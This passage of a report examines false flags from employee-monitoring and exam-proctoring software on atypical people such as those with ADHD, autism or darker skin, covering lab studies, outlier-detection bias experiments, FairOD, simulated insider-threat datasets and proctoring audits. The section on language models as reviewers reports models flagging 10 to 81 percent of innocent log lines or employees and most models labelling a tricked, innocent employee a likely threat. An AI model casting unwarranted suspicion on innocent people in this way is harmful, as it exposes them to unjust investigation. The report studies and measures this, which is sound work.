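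### Sleep timing

Software that tracks working hours may pick up differences in sleep. According to the review *ADHD as a circadian rhythm disorder*, about three-quarters of adults whose ADHD began in childhood have a delayed body clock, with markers such as the evening rise in melatonin coming roughly 90 minutes later than in other adults. Fewer have delayed sleep phase syndrome, a disorder in which people fall asleep and wake up late. *Adult ADHD and Comorbid Somatic Disease* describes a Dutch study by Bijlenga and colleagues that found the syndrome in 26% of 202 adults with ADHD, compared with 2% of 189 controls.

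A steady delay in sleep would matter mainly when comparing people with their peers. Irregular sleep would also be a problem when comparing people with their own history, but the evidence for it is thinner. *Sleep Disturbances in Child and Adolescent Mental Health Disorders* cites evidence that the time young people with ADHD fall asleep varies more from day to day, but it also cites studies that found no significant sleep differences. For adults, *Sleep, rest-activity rhythm, cognitive and emotional symptoms in adult ADHD* notes that few studies have used wrist sensors, which can follow people over many nights, and that their results on the body clock conflict.

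How much of this appears in the logs depends on the employer. A late sleeper with fixed hours may log in at nine like everyone else, but more tired. With flexible hours, the same person may log in at eleven and work until midnight.

Where late hours do show up, a rule that flags late work would affect people with ADHD disproportionately, but most of the late sleepers it flagged would have no ADHD diagnosis to cite as an explanation. If 3% of a workforce has ADHD and the Dutch percentages apply, about 8 employees in 1,000 have both ADHD and delayed sleep phase syndrome, while 19 have the syndrome without ADHD.

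### Gaze, movement and typing

Exam software that compares a student's camera image with those of the rest of the class relies on gaze and movement. Autistic adults differ less from non-autistic adults in both than the stereotype suggests. For *The Behavioral Presentation of Autistic Adults in a Forensic Interview*, Logos, Lim and colleagues (2025) questioned 43 autistic and 41 non-autistic adults by video call, in the style of a police interview about computer hacking. Coders timed the participants' behavior from the recordings. The autistic adults kept their gaze on the camera or the interviewer's face for 60% of the interview, compared with 64% for the others, and made repetitive movements for 67% of it, compared with 63%. Differences within each group were far larger, with standard deviations of 16 to 32 percentage points.

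The autistic adults differed significantly on only three of the 19 measures. They paused longer when speaking, took figurative language more literally and varied their intonation more. None of these differences remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

The 19 measures together did separate the groups. Diagnosis accounted for 45% of the variance in the combined pattern, but with so many measures and only 70 complete recordings, chance alone would produce about 28%, so the separation is weaker than the 45% suggests. It still matters for software that adds many small signals into one score, because a student could look ordinary on each signal but unusual overall.

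In the same recordings, literal interpretation, facial expression, gaze and repetitive movement were uncorrelated among the autistic participants, so a diagnosis reveals little about an individual. A setting that prevents false flags on students who look away may not prevent them on students who rock in their chairs. All the participants had agreed to be filmed, and none had an intellectual disability, so the sample may be missing people with more pronounced movements. Results on autism also do not apply to the tics of Tourette syndrome.

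Some autistic people may even attract fewer flags than average. The diagnostic criteria for autism include insistence on sameness, which a ten-minute interview gives little chance to observe. Someone who opens the same applications in the same order every morning has an unusually narrow baseline and rarely departs from it. That person risks being flagged when the employer imposes a change, such as a new office or a reorganized file system, because even a small departure from such a narrow baseline would score highly.

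People with ADHD may also move more as a task goes on. In *A quantitative analysis of fidgeting in ADHD and its relation to performance*, participants with slower average reaction times made 2.0 arm and leg fidgets per trial during the first 30 trials of a computer task and 3.4 during the last 30. The increase among faster participants, from 2.7 to 3.6, was not statistically significant. Software that set its baseline in the opening minutes of an exam could score a restless student as increasingly anomalous toward the end.

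Research on typing has concentrated on motor impairment. Of the 41 studies in the review *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline*, 25 concern Parkinson's disease, six concern cognitive decline and ten concern psychiatric disorders. *High-accuracy detection of early Parkinson's Disease using multiple characteristics of finger movement* used recordings of people's everyday typing. The signs of the disease it lists include slow key presses, hesitations, uneven timing, and changes as people tire during the day and as the illness progresses. *Mouse movement measures enhance the stop-signal task in adult ADHD assessment* reports that adults' mouse movements during a test of stopping an action correlated with their scores for impulsive ADHD traits.

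This research is meant for diagnosis and doesn't measure false flags. But typing can help detect Parkinson's only because patients type differently from other people, and a monitor that compares typing with a group norm could detect the same difference. A monitor that compares each person's typing with their own history would adapt to slow typing. It would have more trouble with someone who types faster in the morning than in the afternoon, unless it kept separate baselines for different times of day.

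### How observers judge autistic adults

A flag usually goes to a human reviewer, who may add errors. For *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility*, Lim, Young and Brewer (2021) told volunteers not to take an envelope containing $20, left them in a room with it, and then interviewed them on video. All 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic people in the final set truthfully denied taking the money. The 1,410 online participants who passed attention checks each watched one video and rated the person's truthfulness or credibility. On a deception scale from 2 to 12, the autistic people scored an average of 0.86 points higher than the non-autistic people.

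The raters' explanations don't account for the gap. Of those judging truthfulness, 28% mentioned averted gaze and 15% repetitive movement, but neither behavior differed significantly between the groups or explained the difference in ratings. Another 14% mentioned inconsistent demeanor, a change from how the person had behaved earlier. This is a kind of own-history comparison, based on about two minutes of behavior.

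The raters then judged the same person again, this time assuming the person was autistic. The gap shrank to 0.20 points and was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that context helps, although raters who had just answered once may have guessed how the researchers expected their second answer to differ. In a workplace, this remedy too depends on disclosing a diagnosis, in this case to the investigator.

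In *Countering biased judgments of individuals who display autism-characteristic behavior in forensic settings*, Logos, Brewer and Young (2021) scripted a suspect's behavior to isolate its effect on viewers' judgments. Across two experiments, 3,342 people watched a police interrogation in which the suspect either did or did not show autism-related behavior. Viewers judged the suspect who showed it as more deceptive and more likely to be guilty, whether the evidence pointed toward guilt or innocence. A card explaining autism reduced the effect. *The Effect of Autistic Behaviors on Evaluations of Deception and Credibility* (2022) reports three further experiments, which used interviews about people's lives rather than about a suspected crime. The effect was in the same direction but weak.

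Lim and colleagues discuss a contrary result, a 2019 experiment by Maras, Crane and colleagues in which mock jurors found autistic witnesses as credible as non-autistic ones. The witnesses were describing a simulated first-aid incident, and viewers had no obvious reason to suspect anyone of lying. If suspicion explains the difference, people who review flags are badly placed to judge the employee's credibility, because the flag gives them a reason to be suspicious before they have met the employee.

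Innocent autistic people may also give less complete explanations. In *Police suspect interviews with autistic adults*, innocent participants did things in a virtual environment that would later look incriminating, because a "friend" had asked them to. When interviewed, the non-autistic participants gave this explanation for an average of 6.7 of the seven pieces of evidence, and the autistic participants for 5.7. Autistic participants, innocent or guilty, also found the questions harder and the interview more stressful. Only 32 people were in the innocent condition, and they had to answer aloud, whereas an employee who receives a written question about one download has more time to work out which facts the reviewer needs.

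## Experiments on synthetic populations and simulated workplaces

The laboratory studies measured real people but ran no monitoring software. Computer scientists have run detection software on simulated people. Because the researchers choose which simulated people are guilty, they can calculate false-positive rates exactly, which an employer can almost never do. They also choose how the innocent ones behave, which limits what the results can show about atypical people.

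Some of these experiments test outlier detection algorithms, which find unusual records in data without any examples of bad ones. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, examined whether four such algorithms treat two groups of simulated people differently. Each algorithm looks for records that don't fit the rest of the dataset, so it compares people with their peers and not with their own past behavior. The results are relevant to exam software and the peer checks in security products, but not directly to monitoring that compares people with their own history.

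### How three detectors score a record

Each employee can be represented as a point whose position depends on measurements such as downloads per day and the hour of the first sign-in. Employees with similar habits are close together.

Local Outlier Factor (LOF) measures how dense a person's surroundings are compared with those of the people nearby. It finds the person's k nearest neighbors, with k chosen by the operator, and turns the average distance to them into a density. It then divides the neighbors' average density by the person's own. A score near 1 means the person's surroundings are about as dense as the neighbors'. A score of 2 means the neighbors' surroundings are twice as dense.

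Isolation Forest counts how many random cuts it takes to separate a person from everyone else. It picks a measurement at random, splits the data at a random value, and keeps splitting the pieces until each person is alone. People far from the crowd are usually alone after a few cuts. The algorithm repeats this on many random samples and converts the average number of cuts, h, into a score:

score = 2^(−h / c)

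The constant c depends on the sample size. Ding and colleagues used 100 rounds of 256 records each, so c is about 10.2. A person who takes 10.2 cuts to isolate therefore scores 0.5, and a person who takes five cuts scores 0.71.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then rebuilds the record from them. The anomaly score is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version. Training reduces the total error over all records, so the network becomes good at rebuilding common patterns. A small group with different habits adds little to that total, so its members can keep high scores even if they have done nothing wrong.

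### Changing one group at a time

Ding and colleagues simulated two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each. In the main runs, 100 people in each group (10%) were culprits, the people a detector should find. Each person had 15 measurements. Five were related to wrongdoing, five differed between the groups but were unrelated to wrongdoing, and five were irrelevant. The culprits were clustered in some runs, all behaving alike as colluding fraudsters might, and scattered in others, each unusual in a different way.

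The researchers then changed group B in one respect at a time. Besides the three detectors above, they tested FairOD, an autoencoder whose training includes a penalty for treating groups differently.

The researchers tuned most of the detectors using their knowledge of who the culprits were, an advantage no employer has. They also set each threshold so that the number of people flagged equaled the number of culprits. Every innocent person flagged therefore meant a culprit missed, and a detector that flagged fewer people in one group had to flag more in the other.

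| Change to group B | LOF | Isolation Forest | Autoencoder | FairOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer members | More false flags on A | More false flags on B | More false flags on B | Little difference |
| Fewer culprits | Lower precision for B | Lower precision for B | Lower precision for B | Lower precision for B |
| More variable, clustered culprits | Little difference | Slightly more false flags on B | Little difference | Little difference |
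| More variable, scattered culprits | More false flags on B | More false flags on B | More false flags on B | More false flags on B |
| Higher average on the measurements related to wrongdoing | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Split into small subgroups, clustered culprits | Many more false flags on B | Slightly more false flags on B | More false flags on B | More false flags on B |

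Ding and colleagues removed up to 80% of group B at random. The remaining members were farther apart, so Isolation Forest needed fewer cuts to isolate them and flagged far more of them, including many innocent people. LOF had the opposite bias. B's culprits no longer stood out locally because their innocent neighbors were also spread out, and the flags shifted to innocent members of A. A vendor that replaced LOF with Isolation Forest could therefore shift false flags from the majority to a minority without changing anything else in the product.

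Removing culprits only from B lowered precision for B in all four detectors, but most of that drop can arise just from B having fewer culprits to catch. In the most extreme run, A had 100 culprits and B had 20, with 900 innocent people in each group. A detector that caught 90% of culprits and falsely flagged 2% of innocent people in both groups would have a precision of 83% in A and 50% in B, even though innocent people in both groups would be equally likely to be flagged.

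The test that made B more variable most closely matches the question about ADHD. The added variability made little difference when the culprits were tightly clustered, because they still stood out. When the culprits were scattered, all four detectors flagged more of B's innocent members and missed more of its culprits. An employer looking for individuals who act alone is probably closer to the scattered case.

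In the scattered runs, Ding and colleagues multiplied B's variance by up to 3, which makes the standard deviation up to 1.7 times as large. The laboratory ratio of 1.19 for adults with ADHD corresponds to a variance only 1.4 times as large. The experiment supports the direction of the effect, but the smaller difference measured in adults with ADHD would probably produce a smaller effect.

Raising B's average on the measurements related to wrongdoing had no effect, unlike in the earlier arithmetic for peer comparison, where a high usual level led to many false flags. Each member of B had hundreds of others who had shifted in the same way. Together they formed a dense cluster, well separated from A on the measurements that distinguish the groups, whereas the only night worker in a team has no such cluster to belong to.

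**Small subgroups.** To imitate people who conceal their group membership, Ding and colleagues gave up to 40% of B's members some of A's typical values on the five measurements that distinguish the groups. Because the borrowed values differed from person to person, B broke up into many small clusters. LOF flagged more and more of these clusters, and beyond a certain point it flagged nobody in A. Isolation Forest was much less affected because it can isolate a culprit using only the measurements related to wrongdoing.

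A group can also be this mixed when no one is concealing anything. Among the autistic adults in Logos and colleagues' video interviews, for example, gaze and repetitive movement were uncorrelated. "Neurodivergent" covers an even wider range of people, so the subgroup test may be more relevant to them than any test that treats B as a single group with shared habits.

### Why natural differences have the same effect

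Ding and colleagues argue that noisy measurement is only part of the reason for false flags, because groups can differ naturally in the same ways that noise makes them differ. On their account, measuring people more accurately would solve only part of the problem.

Variance is the simplest case. Adding bell-shaped noise to a bell-shaped set of measurements produces a wider bell curve. A detector receives the same numbers whether the equipment measured B badly or B's members really do vary more, so it produces the same false flags. The researchers also repeated the test of unequal base rates by simulating groups whose base rates differed from the start, instead of deleting people, and got similar results.

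Ding and colleagues cite a dispute from 2011, when technology companies including Google and Facebook tried to block fake accounts by looking for uncommon names. They point out that African first names naturally vary widely, so a check for uncommon names could discriminate even if every name in the data were correct.

For LOF, their mathematical analysis gives a formula that shows how much company a person needs. Suppose a person belongs to a cluster of n people, fewer than the k neighbors that the algorithm examines. Then approximately

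LOF score = n/k + (1 − n/k) × (gap / spacing)

The gap is the distance from the cluster to the main crowd, and the spacing is the typical distance between people in that crowd. If the gap is three times the spacing and k is 240, the value chosen by tuning in several of the clustered runs, a cluster of 100 culprits scores 2.2 and a cluster of 20 innocent people at the same distance scores 2.8. The algorithm ranks the innocent people above the culprits only because there are fewer of them.

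The same formula shows why culprits in a thinly spread group are hard to find. If the crowd near the 100 culprits is more spread out, so that the gap is only 1.5 times the spacing, their score falls to 1.3. When the gap equals the spacing, their score is 1, the same as an ordinary person's.

### A detector trained to flag groups equally

FairOD is an attempt to correct the problem during training. Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021), in *FAIROD*, started with an ordinary autoencoder and added two penalties to the quantity that training minimizes:

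loss = α × reconstruction error + (1 − α) × group correlation + γ × ranking loss

The group correlation is the absolute correlation between people's anomaly scores and their group membership. Reducing it pushes the two groups toward equal flag rates. On its own, this penalty would allow a detector to equalize the rates by flagging members of one group at random, which the researchers call laziness. The ranking loss discourages this by penalizing departures from the ordinary autoencoder's ranking of people within each group, especially at the top. The settings α and γ control the balance.

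Shekhar and colleagues tested FairOD on six datasets, adjusted so that about 5% of each group were outliers. Few of these datasets involve misconduct. In the census data, for instance, the "outliers" are people with high incomes.

| Dataset and smaller group | Flag rate with ordinary autoencoder (larger / smaller group) | Flag rate with FairOD (larger / smaller group) |
|---|---|---|
| First synthetic dataset | 2.6% / 12.8% | 5.0% / 5.0% |
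| Second synthetic dataset | 3.6% / 8.1% | 5.0% / 5.0% |
| Tweets, African-American dialect | 3.7% / 10.2% | 4.9% / 5.3% |
| Census incomes, women | 3.6% / 4.3% | 5.0% / 5.1% |
| Credit card clients, aged 25 or under | 4.5% / 6.4% | 4.7% / 6.6% |
| Web advertisements, random groups | 2.9% / 3.2% | 5.0% / 5.0% |

The first synthetic dataset has 2,000 people in the larger group and 400 in the smaller. The ordinary autoencoder flagged about 51 of the 400, although only about 20 were outliers, so it falsely flagged at least 8% of the smaller group's members who were not outliers. In the larger group it flagged about 52 people, so its false-positive rate there was below 3% even if every flag was wrong. FairOD cut the flags on the smaller group to 20 and raised those on the larger group to 100, roughly the true number of outliers in each.

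FairOD reduced detection performance only modestly. Average precision, which measures how well a ranking puts the true outliers at the top, rose from 0.58 to 0.76 for the smaller group and fell from 0.88 to 0.82 for the larger one. Across the six datasets, FairOD detected outliers about as well overall as the ordinary autoencoder. In the credit card data, however, it barely improved fairness, since younger clients' flag rate remained about two percentage points higher.

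Preserving the original ranking also preserves its mistakes. If the ordinary detector ranks innocent night workers as more anomalous than everyone else in their group, FairOD might flag fewer people from that group, but it would still flag the night workers first.

Ding and colleagues found further weaknesses in their tests. FairOD performed well when B was small. When B consisted of many small subgroups, FairOD kept the two groups' flag rates fairly close but still had a higher false-positive rate for B. This can happen because one group's flags can include more innocent people than the same number of flags in the other group. For example, if each group has 900 innocent people and a detector flags 100 people in each, and 90 of those flagged in A are culprits but only 50 of those in B, the false-positive rates are 1.1% for A and 5.6% for B.

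That failure depends on wrongdoing being common, and in the simulation one person in ten was a culprit. Insider threats are so rare that equal flag rates would mean nearly equal false-positive rates. FairOD's goal is therefore more useful for detecting them than the 2024 tests suggest, provided the detector achieves it.

Training is the harder obstacle, because FairOD requires training data that records each person's group. Shekhar and colleagues designed it to score new people without that information, noting that using it for decisions is unlawful in many settings, including employment. An employer usually knows who is new or back from leave and could train on that, but it seldom has a complete list of who has ADHD or is autistic, and compiling one would itself create a privacy risk.

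FairOD can also handle several characteristics by adding a penalty for each. But even if it treats recruits the same as other staff, and autistic staff the same as non-autistic staff, it may still treat autistic recruits differently. Shekhar and colleagues avoided training on such combinations because the groups become too small for stable results.

Ding and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold or training a separate detector for each group. Both require knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, and neither helps people who are unusual within their own group.

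### A simulated company with five insiders

Research on insider threat has relied heavily on Carnegie Mellon University's simulated CERT data. Release 6.2 covers January 2010 to June 2011 and includes sign-ins, files, removable devices, email and web use. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) uses this release with 4,000 users, five of them malicious. That base rate of 0.125% is far more realistic than the 7% in the release described earlier.

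The method updates an estimate of whether each user is loyal, negligent, disgruntled or malicious as evidence arrives. It compares the user's activity with shared models of how each type behaves, so it does not rely purely on a personal baseline. A simulated committee of 25 "certifiers", which could stand for detectors or human reviewers, recommends responses ranging from extra monitoring to suspending access. To test robustness, the researchers made three or nine of the certifiers malicious or faulty.

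The paper's most useful measure of the effect on innocent employees is the share of benign users who ever receive an intervention. At the most sensitive setting reported for early detection, this was 1.54% with three bad certifiers, or about 62 people in a company of this size, and 1.58% with nine. At the same setting with three bad certifiers, the method caught 28.3% of malicious users before they removed any data, an average of 1.4 out of five. It intervened against roughly 43 innocent people for every insider it caught in time.

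This measure is easier to interpret than a rate per event or per day because it counts people. But it grows with the length of the observation period, so a rate is meaningful only if the period is stated. The paper describes runs of about a month. The measure also counts a person once whether the software intervenes once or every day, so it can't show whether a few people receive most of the interventions.

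The researchers also simulated a change in innocent behavior, like one a merger or a new computer system might cause. Starting on day 5, 10 or 15, they shifted innocent users' normal activity and added some random variation. More innocent users received interventions the longer the company operated under the changed conditions. The paper proposes re-estimating normal behavior after the change. That suits a merger, which affects everyone at a known time, but shared models would not adapt to one person who returns from leave to a different schedule.

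Under the paper's assumptions, false flags might even harm security. In its model, repeated adverse interventions make users feel that they have lost something, which makes them more willing to take risks. The simulation assumes this effect and does not test it.

Results on CERT also show how much reported success depends on the test. Flynt (2026) reports in *OrgForge-IT* that a transformer model that learns normal sequences of user activity reached 96.61% accuracy on combined CERT releases. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* trained the same type of model with five malicious users among 4,000, and the model missed all five in one set of runs and 95% in another. Software that flagged none of the 4,000 users would be 99.9% accurate.

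### Language models as reviewers

Companies can also give activity logs to a large language model and ask which employees look suspicious. The model may have no numerical baseline. Its answer depends on its instructions, its training, and any history it is given.

Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025), in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, generated 385 artificial log lines, four of which showed an insider threat. They sent the lines in batches of 32 to Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, and repeated the test three times. Both models found all four threats every time. Claude Sonnet 3.7 also flagged an average of 10.1% of the 381 ordinary lines, and GPT-4o flagged 44.5%. On a separate set containing no threats, they flagged 11.7% and 46.0% of lines, respectively.

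These rates are per log line, so the burden on a person would be much greater. If mistakes were independent, an innocent employee who generated 20 log lines would have an 88% chance of at least one flag at the lower rate. In practice, one person's log lines resemble each other, so the flags would probably fall repeatedly on the same people. Newer models have replaced both models tested, so these rates are a poor estimate of what a company would get today.

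Flynt instead counted people in OrgForge-IT, a simulated company in which ordinary software determines what happens and a language model writes only the text of messages and documents. This prevents contradictions, such as one record placing an incident at 3 a.m. and another at 9 a.m. The test data cover 51 days and include three employees who become threats. Of the 2,904 records visible to the detector, 106 belong to a threat.

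The test has three stages:

1. A language model reads records from before any threat begins and names employees who look anomalous. Everyone it names is a false positive.
2. The model reads the later records in seven-day windows and escalates anyone with at least two warning signs.
3. For each person escalated, the model reads the full activity timeline and message history, then classifies the person as innocent, suspicious or a likely threat.

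Flynt ran ten models through these stages. The main score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, calculated from the final classifications. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both scored 0.80. Each identified both insiders covered by this part of the test and wrongly accused one innocent employee, which gives a precision of two-thirds and a detection rate of 100%.

In the first stage, however, DeepSeek named one of 48 innocent employees (2.1%), while Llama named 39 (81.3%). The final F1 score doesn't reflect this difference because it leaves out people whom the model investigates and then clears, even though a model, and perhaps an employer, still reads their messages. The difference appears in the F1 scores for the escalation stage, which were 0.80 for DeepSeek and 0.093 for Llama.

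The low rate is also imprecise, because one flag among only 48 innocent people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 11%.

| Study and system | What the rate counts | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* | Benign users who ever receive an intervention | 1.54% |
| Flynt, DeepSeek v3.2 | Innocent employees named before any threat begins | 2.1% |
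| Flynt, Llama 3.3 70B | Innocent employees named before any threat begins | 81.3% |
| Gelman and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Ordinary log lines | 10.1% |
| Gelman and colleagues, GPT-4o | Ordinary log lines | 44.5% |

Chris was the innocent employee whom both DeepSeek and Llama accused. In the simulation, a malicious colleague tricked Chris in a phone call, and 17 minutes later someone signed in to Chris's account from an unfamiliar computer and a home internet address. All ten models linked the call to the sign-in, but eight still classified Chris as suspicious or a likely threat.

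Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 cleared Chris by comparing the suspicious session with Chris's own history. Chris normally used an Apple phone or an Android device and approved sign-ins through a notification or text message. The suspicious session used a Mac and a different kind of code, while Chris's usual work continued elsewhere. The personal baseline protected an innocent person because the session was so unlike Chris's usual behavior that it pointed to someone else. A baseline would offer less protection to an employee who often switches devices and work locations, because an intruder's session could pass for the employee's own.

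### Atypical people in the simulations

None of these workplace experiments reports false-positive rates by disability, length of service or leave. OrgForge-IT's answer file records whether an event belongs to a threat, the class of threat and the behavior involved. Gelman and colleagues' log lines contain usernames and technical details such as addresses and commands. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* gives one false-positive rate for all benign users. Even if the overall rate in these tests were very low, the flags could still have fallen mainly on atypical people.

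The innocent employees in OrgForge-IT also have unusually regular habits. Their normal sign-in records show a morning sign-in and sometimes another around midday, from a known device and a company address. The disgruntled insider signs in early in the morning or in the evening, and the malicious one between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m. Some of the warning signs are messages with harmless content that are suspicious only because they were sent late at night. A model that treats night work as evidence of guilt can therefore do well in this simulation but falsely flag people with delayed sleep at a real company.

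OrgForge-IT also treats tone as a sign of a threat. It makes the disgruntled insider's messages passive-aggressive and the malicious insider's deliberately neutral, but real employees write bluntly or flatly for many innocent reasons.

More varied simulations appear to be harder for detection methods. Flynt cites results from Chimera, another simulated company, where existing methods averaged an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.99 on CERT. Chimera includes 15 types of insider attack, so the lower score doesn't isolate the effect of more varied innocent behavior.

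OrgForge-IT could support a direct test because its code is public and its software controls every event. A researcher could run the same company twice, changing only one innocent employee's sign-in hours from morning to night, and compare the results. Repeating this for recruits, people back from leave and people with irregular bursts of work would show which innocent habits cause false flags. The test would need a much larger workforce than Flynt's. An experiment with two separate groups needs about 1,140 innocent people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the false-positive rate from 2% to 4%.

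Such a test could establish that a particular detector flags innocent night workers more often than innocent day workers, and by how much. But a simulation needs to be told how many autistic employees work at night and how much a person with ADHD varies from one working day to the next, so it can't establish either figure. Both have to come from the logs of real people.

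## Flag rates measured in exam proctoring

Online exams are one of the few settings where researchers have counted how often software flags different groups of real people. They have compared flag rates by skin tone, race, sex, age and nationality. No published study appears to have compared them by disability, ADHD, autism or accommodation status. Few of the products involved use a baseline. Proctorio compares each student with the class, while the others apply fixed rules or trained models.

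### Skin tone and undetected faces

Respondus Monitor films students through their webcams and flags events such as a missing face, a second person in view or a dropped internet connection. It weighs the flags and rates each exam session as low, medium or high priority for review. Respondus says the rating uses data from the webcam video, the student's device and network, and the student's actions in the exam. None of these sources involves the student's earlier exams or classmates.

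*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues, 2022) examined the proctoring reports that instructors at the University of Louisville received in fall 2020 for one exam in each of four large science courses. The researchers sorted 357 students into three groups by skin tone, using the photograph each student took at the start of the exam.

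| Average per student | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per exam | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |
| Share of exam time with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

"Missing from frame" flags account for about four-fifths of the difference in flagging between students with darker and lighter skin. The software also seems to have magnified the disparity in face detection. It failed to detect the faces of students with darker skin for 22% of the exam and those of students with lighter skin for 8%, a ratio of less than three, but it flagged the darker group for nearly five times as much of the exam. A rule that ignores short gaps in detection and flags long ones could have this effect.

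The researchers compared the groups by rank, so a few students with very high flag counts cannot account for the result, though they may have inflated the averages. One student with 57 flags would raise the average of a 41-person group by 1.4.

Women with darker skin received 5.6 times as many flags as women with lighter skin. Most of the differences for men with darker skin were not statistically significant, but the study included only 17 of these men, compared with 24 women, so it can't show that the men fared better. The software detected the men's faces for 81% of the exam, barely more than the women's 78%. The women also had more internet interruptions, which may explain some of their extra flags.

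To find out whether behavior explained the gap, Yoder-Himes and colleagues watched the 298 videos still available. They saw possible cheating in 12, none of which showed a Black student. Students of all skin tones were about equally likely to cover part of their face, leave the frame or have noise in the room. But the researchers noted only whether a student moved out of view, not how often, so they could not match movements to flags.

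The University of Denver's *Inclusive Use of Proctoring Technology* attributes the problem mostly to lighting. The Louisville videos only partly support this. Students with darker or medium skin tones were somewhat more likely to have light behind or beside them. But lighting did not differ significantly by race, and the software still flagged Black students more than White students.

The study covers one university and one version of the software, and it pools four courses without adjusting for differences between their exams. Two raters chose the same category on a six-point skin-tone scale for only 47% of a sample, so the researchers merged the scale into three groups. These problems alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large, but its exact size is uncertain.

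These results are evidence of a measurement fault, since the software flagged students because it could not find their faces, not because they departed from a record of normal behavior. The same fault could affect a baseline system that relied on a camera. If the system compared students with their class, a student whose face often went undetected might seem to move unusually. If it compared students with their own past exams, it would adapt to a face that went undetected about as often in every exam, but a new room or lamp could then look like a change in behavior.

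### Changes to Respondus Monitor since 2020

Respondus has changed the product considerably. The company had published a white paper on the fairness of its face detection by October 2022, when Virginia Commonwealth University (2022) told its staff about it. The tests used a public collection of videos called Casual Conversations. According to Florida Gulf Coast University's *Respondus Monitor Enhancements* (2023), the company used to check periodically whether age, gender or skin tone affected results, and now checks whenever it changes the code. The notice does not mention disability.

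Longwood University describes a new computer vision engine that greatly reduces false flags. Baylor University's *Enhanced Flagging for Respondus Monitor* reports that the false-positive rate fell by 80% in one year. Both are the vendor's claims about the overall rate, which can fall without changing the ratio between groups. If "missing from frame" flags fell by 80% in every group, the Louisville averages would become 0.96 for darker skin and 0.17 for lighter skin, still nearly six to one. Students with darker skin would, however, receive about four fewer of these flags per exam.

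Instructors can also relax the rules with the "Relaxed" setting, which checks mainly for a person somewhere in the picture instead of a clearly visible face. Respondus recommends it for exams in which students use books or write on paper. The "Strict" setting adds a flag for a partly hidden face. According to Grand Valley State University's *Sensitivity Levels for Respondus Monitor Proctoring Results*, an instructor can switch settings after the exam, and the software immediately recalculates the priorities. The same recording can therefore produce different flags in two courses.

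Respondus turned off face detection for every user at the University of Alabama because of concerns about how it worked, according to the university's *Important Respondus Monitor Announcement*. Elsewhere, the amount of footage is growing, as Respondus Monitor has supported a second camera since February 2026, according to UCLA (2026).

### Whether flags identify cheating

The Louisville data allow a rough estimate of how well the software's ratings identify possible cheaters. The software rated about 18% of students medium or high priority. If the same share applied to the 298 videos, about 54 had one of those ratings. Four of the 12 possible cheaters were among them, or about 7% of the 54. Choosing videos at random would have found a possible cheater about 4% of the time, and with only 12 cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

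The other eight possible cheaters had low-priority sessions, so an instructor who watched only the medium- and high-priority sessions would have missed two-thirds of the total. The real precision may be higher than 7%, because the researchers counted uncertain cases as not cheating.

Tweissi, Al Etaiwi and Al Eisawi (2022), in *The Accuracy of AI-Based Automatic Proctoring in Online Exams*, compared a program's decisions with those of human reviewers. They judged the program wrong in 74 of 244 exam attempts, or 30%. It found violations at an average rate of 35.61%, compared with 25.95% for the humans, so it tended to find too many. If the human reviewers missed some cheating, the program's true error rate would be different.

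An experiment avoids this difficulty because the researchers know who cheated. Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, paid 30 computer science students at the University of Twente to take a mock exam. They asked six to cheat and five to act nervously but answer honestly. The other 19 took the test normally.

Proctorio's suspicion levels run from 0 to 100, and by default 60 or more counts as high. With the default settings, no student reached 60, so the software flagged neither the honest students nor the cheaters. Two honest students had the highest levels, 51 and 49, and the one with 49 was acting nervously. Human reviewers, who could see where the software had marked the recordings, caught one cheater and wrongly suspected one honest student.

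The researchers also tried two groups of settings designed to expose the students they knew had cheated, one giving more weight to sound and the other to typing. With each group of settings, three of the six cheaters reached 60 on at least one attempt, but so did three of the 24 honest students. Proctorio therefore avoided flagging honest students only with a setting that was too lenient to catch any cheaters.

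With the typing settings, two of the five honest students who were acting nervous reached 60, compared with one of the 19 honest students who were behaving normally. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. This is a hint that restless students might attract more flags, but the sample is tiny, and students paid to act nervous may move differently from students with tics or ADHD.

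Some universities avoid thresholds and review a fixed share of the class. Bergmans and colleagues cite advice from the technical university in Eindhoven to check the 20% of students with the highest suspicion levels. With the default settings, that group contained only one of the six cheaters in their study.

### Human proctors, AI alerts and nationality

Defenders of automated monitoring can reply that human proctors who work without software are biased too. The best evidence for this comes from the Duolingo English Test, an online exam that many people take to apply to universities. After the test, human proctors watch a recording, consider signals from AI models and decide whether the test taker broke the rules.

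In *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, Belzak, Burstein and von Davier (2025) found that nationality may influence proctors' decisions, while gender and age do not. Proctors were less likely to find violations by test takers of similar nationality to their own than by others. Decisions that used AI signals may have been less prone to this bias than decisions based on human judgment alone, though the researchers say this finding needs more support.

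The comparison may also involve different kinds of evidence. If AI signals tend to concern clear events, such as another person entering the room, they leave proctors less room for bias than a glance does. The researchers also have a stake in the result, because Duolingo (2025) lists Belzak and von Davier among the test's researchers and describes Burstein presenting its work.

A later experiment at the company tested what proctors do when an alert is wrong. For *When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025), Duolingo staff added fake alerts to real recordings of people whose scores the company had already certified. The alerts were for suspected "copy-typing", or typing out text from another source. Proctors did not know that any alerts were fake. Each of the two rounds used 170 test sessions.

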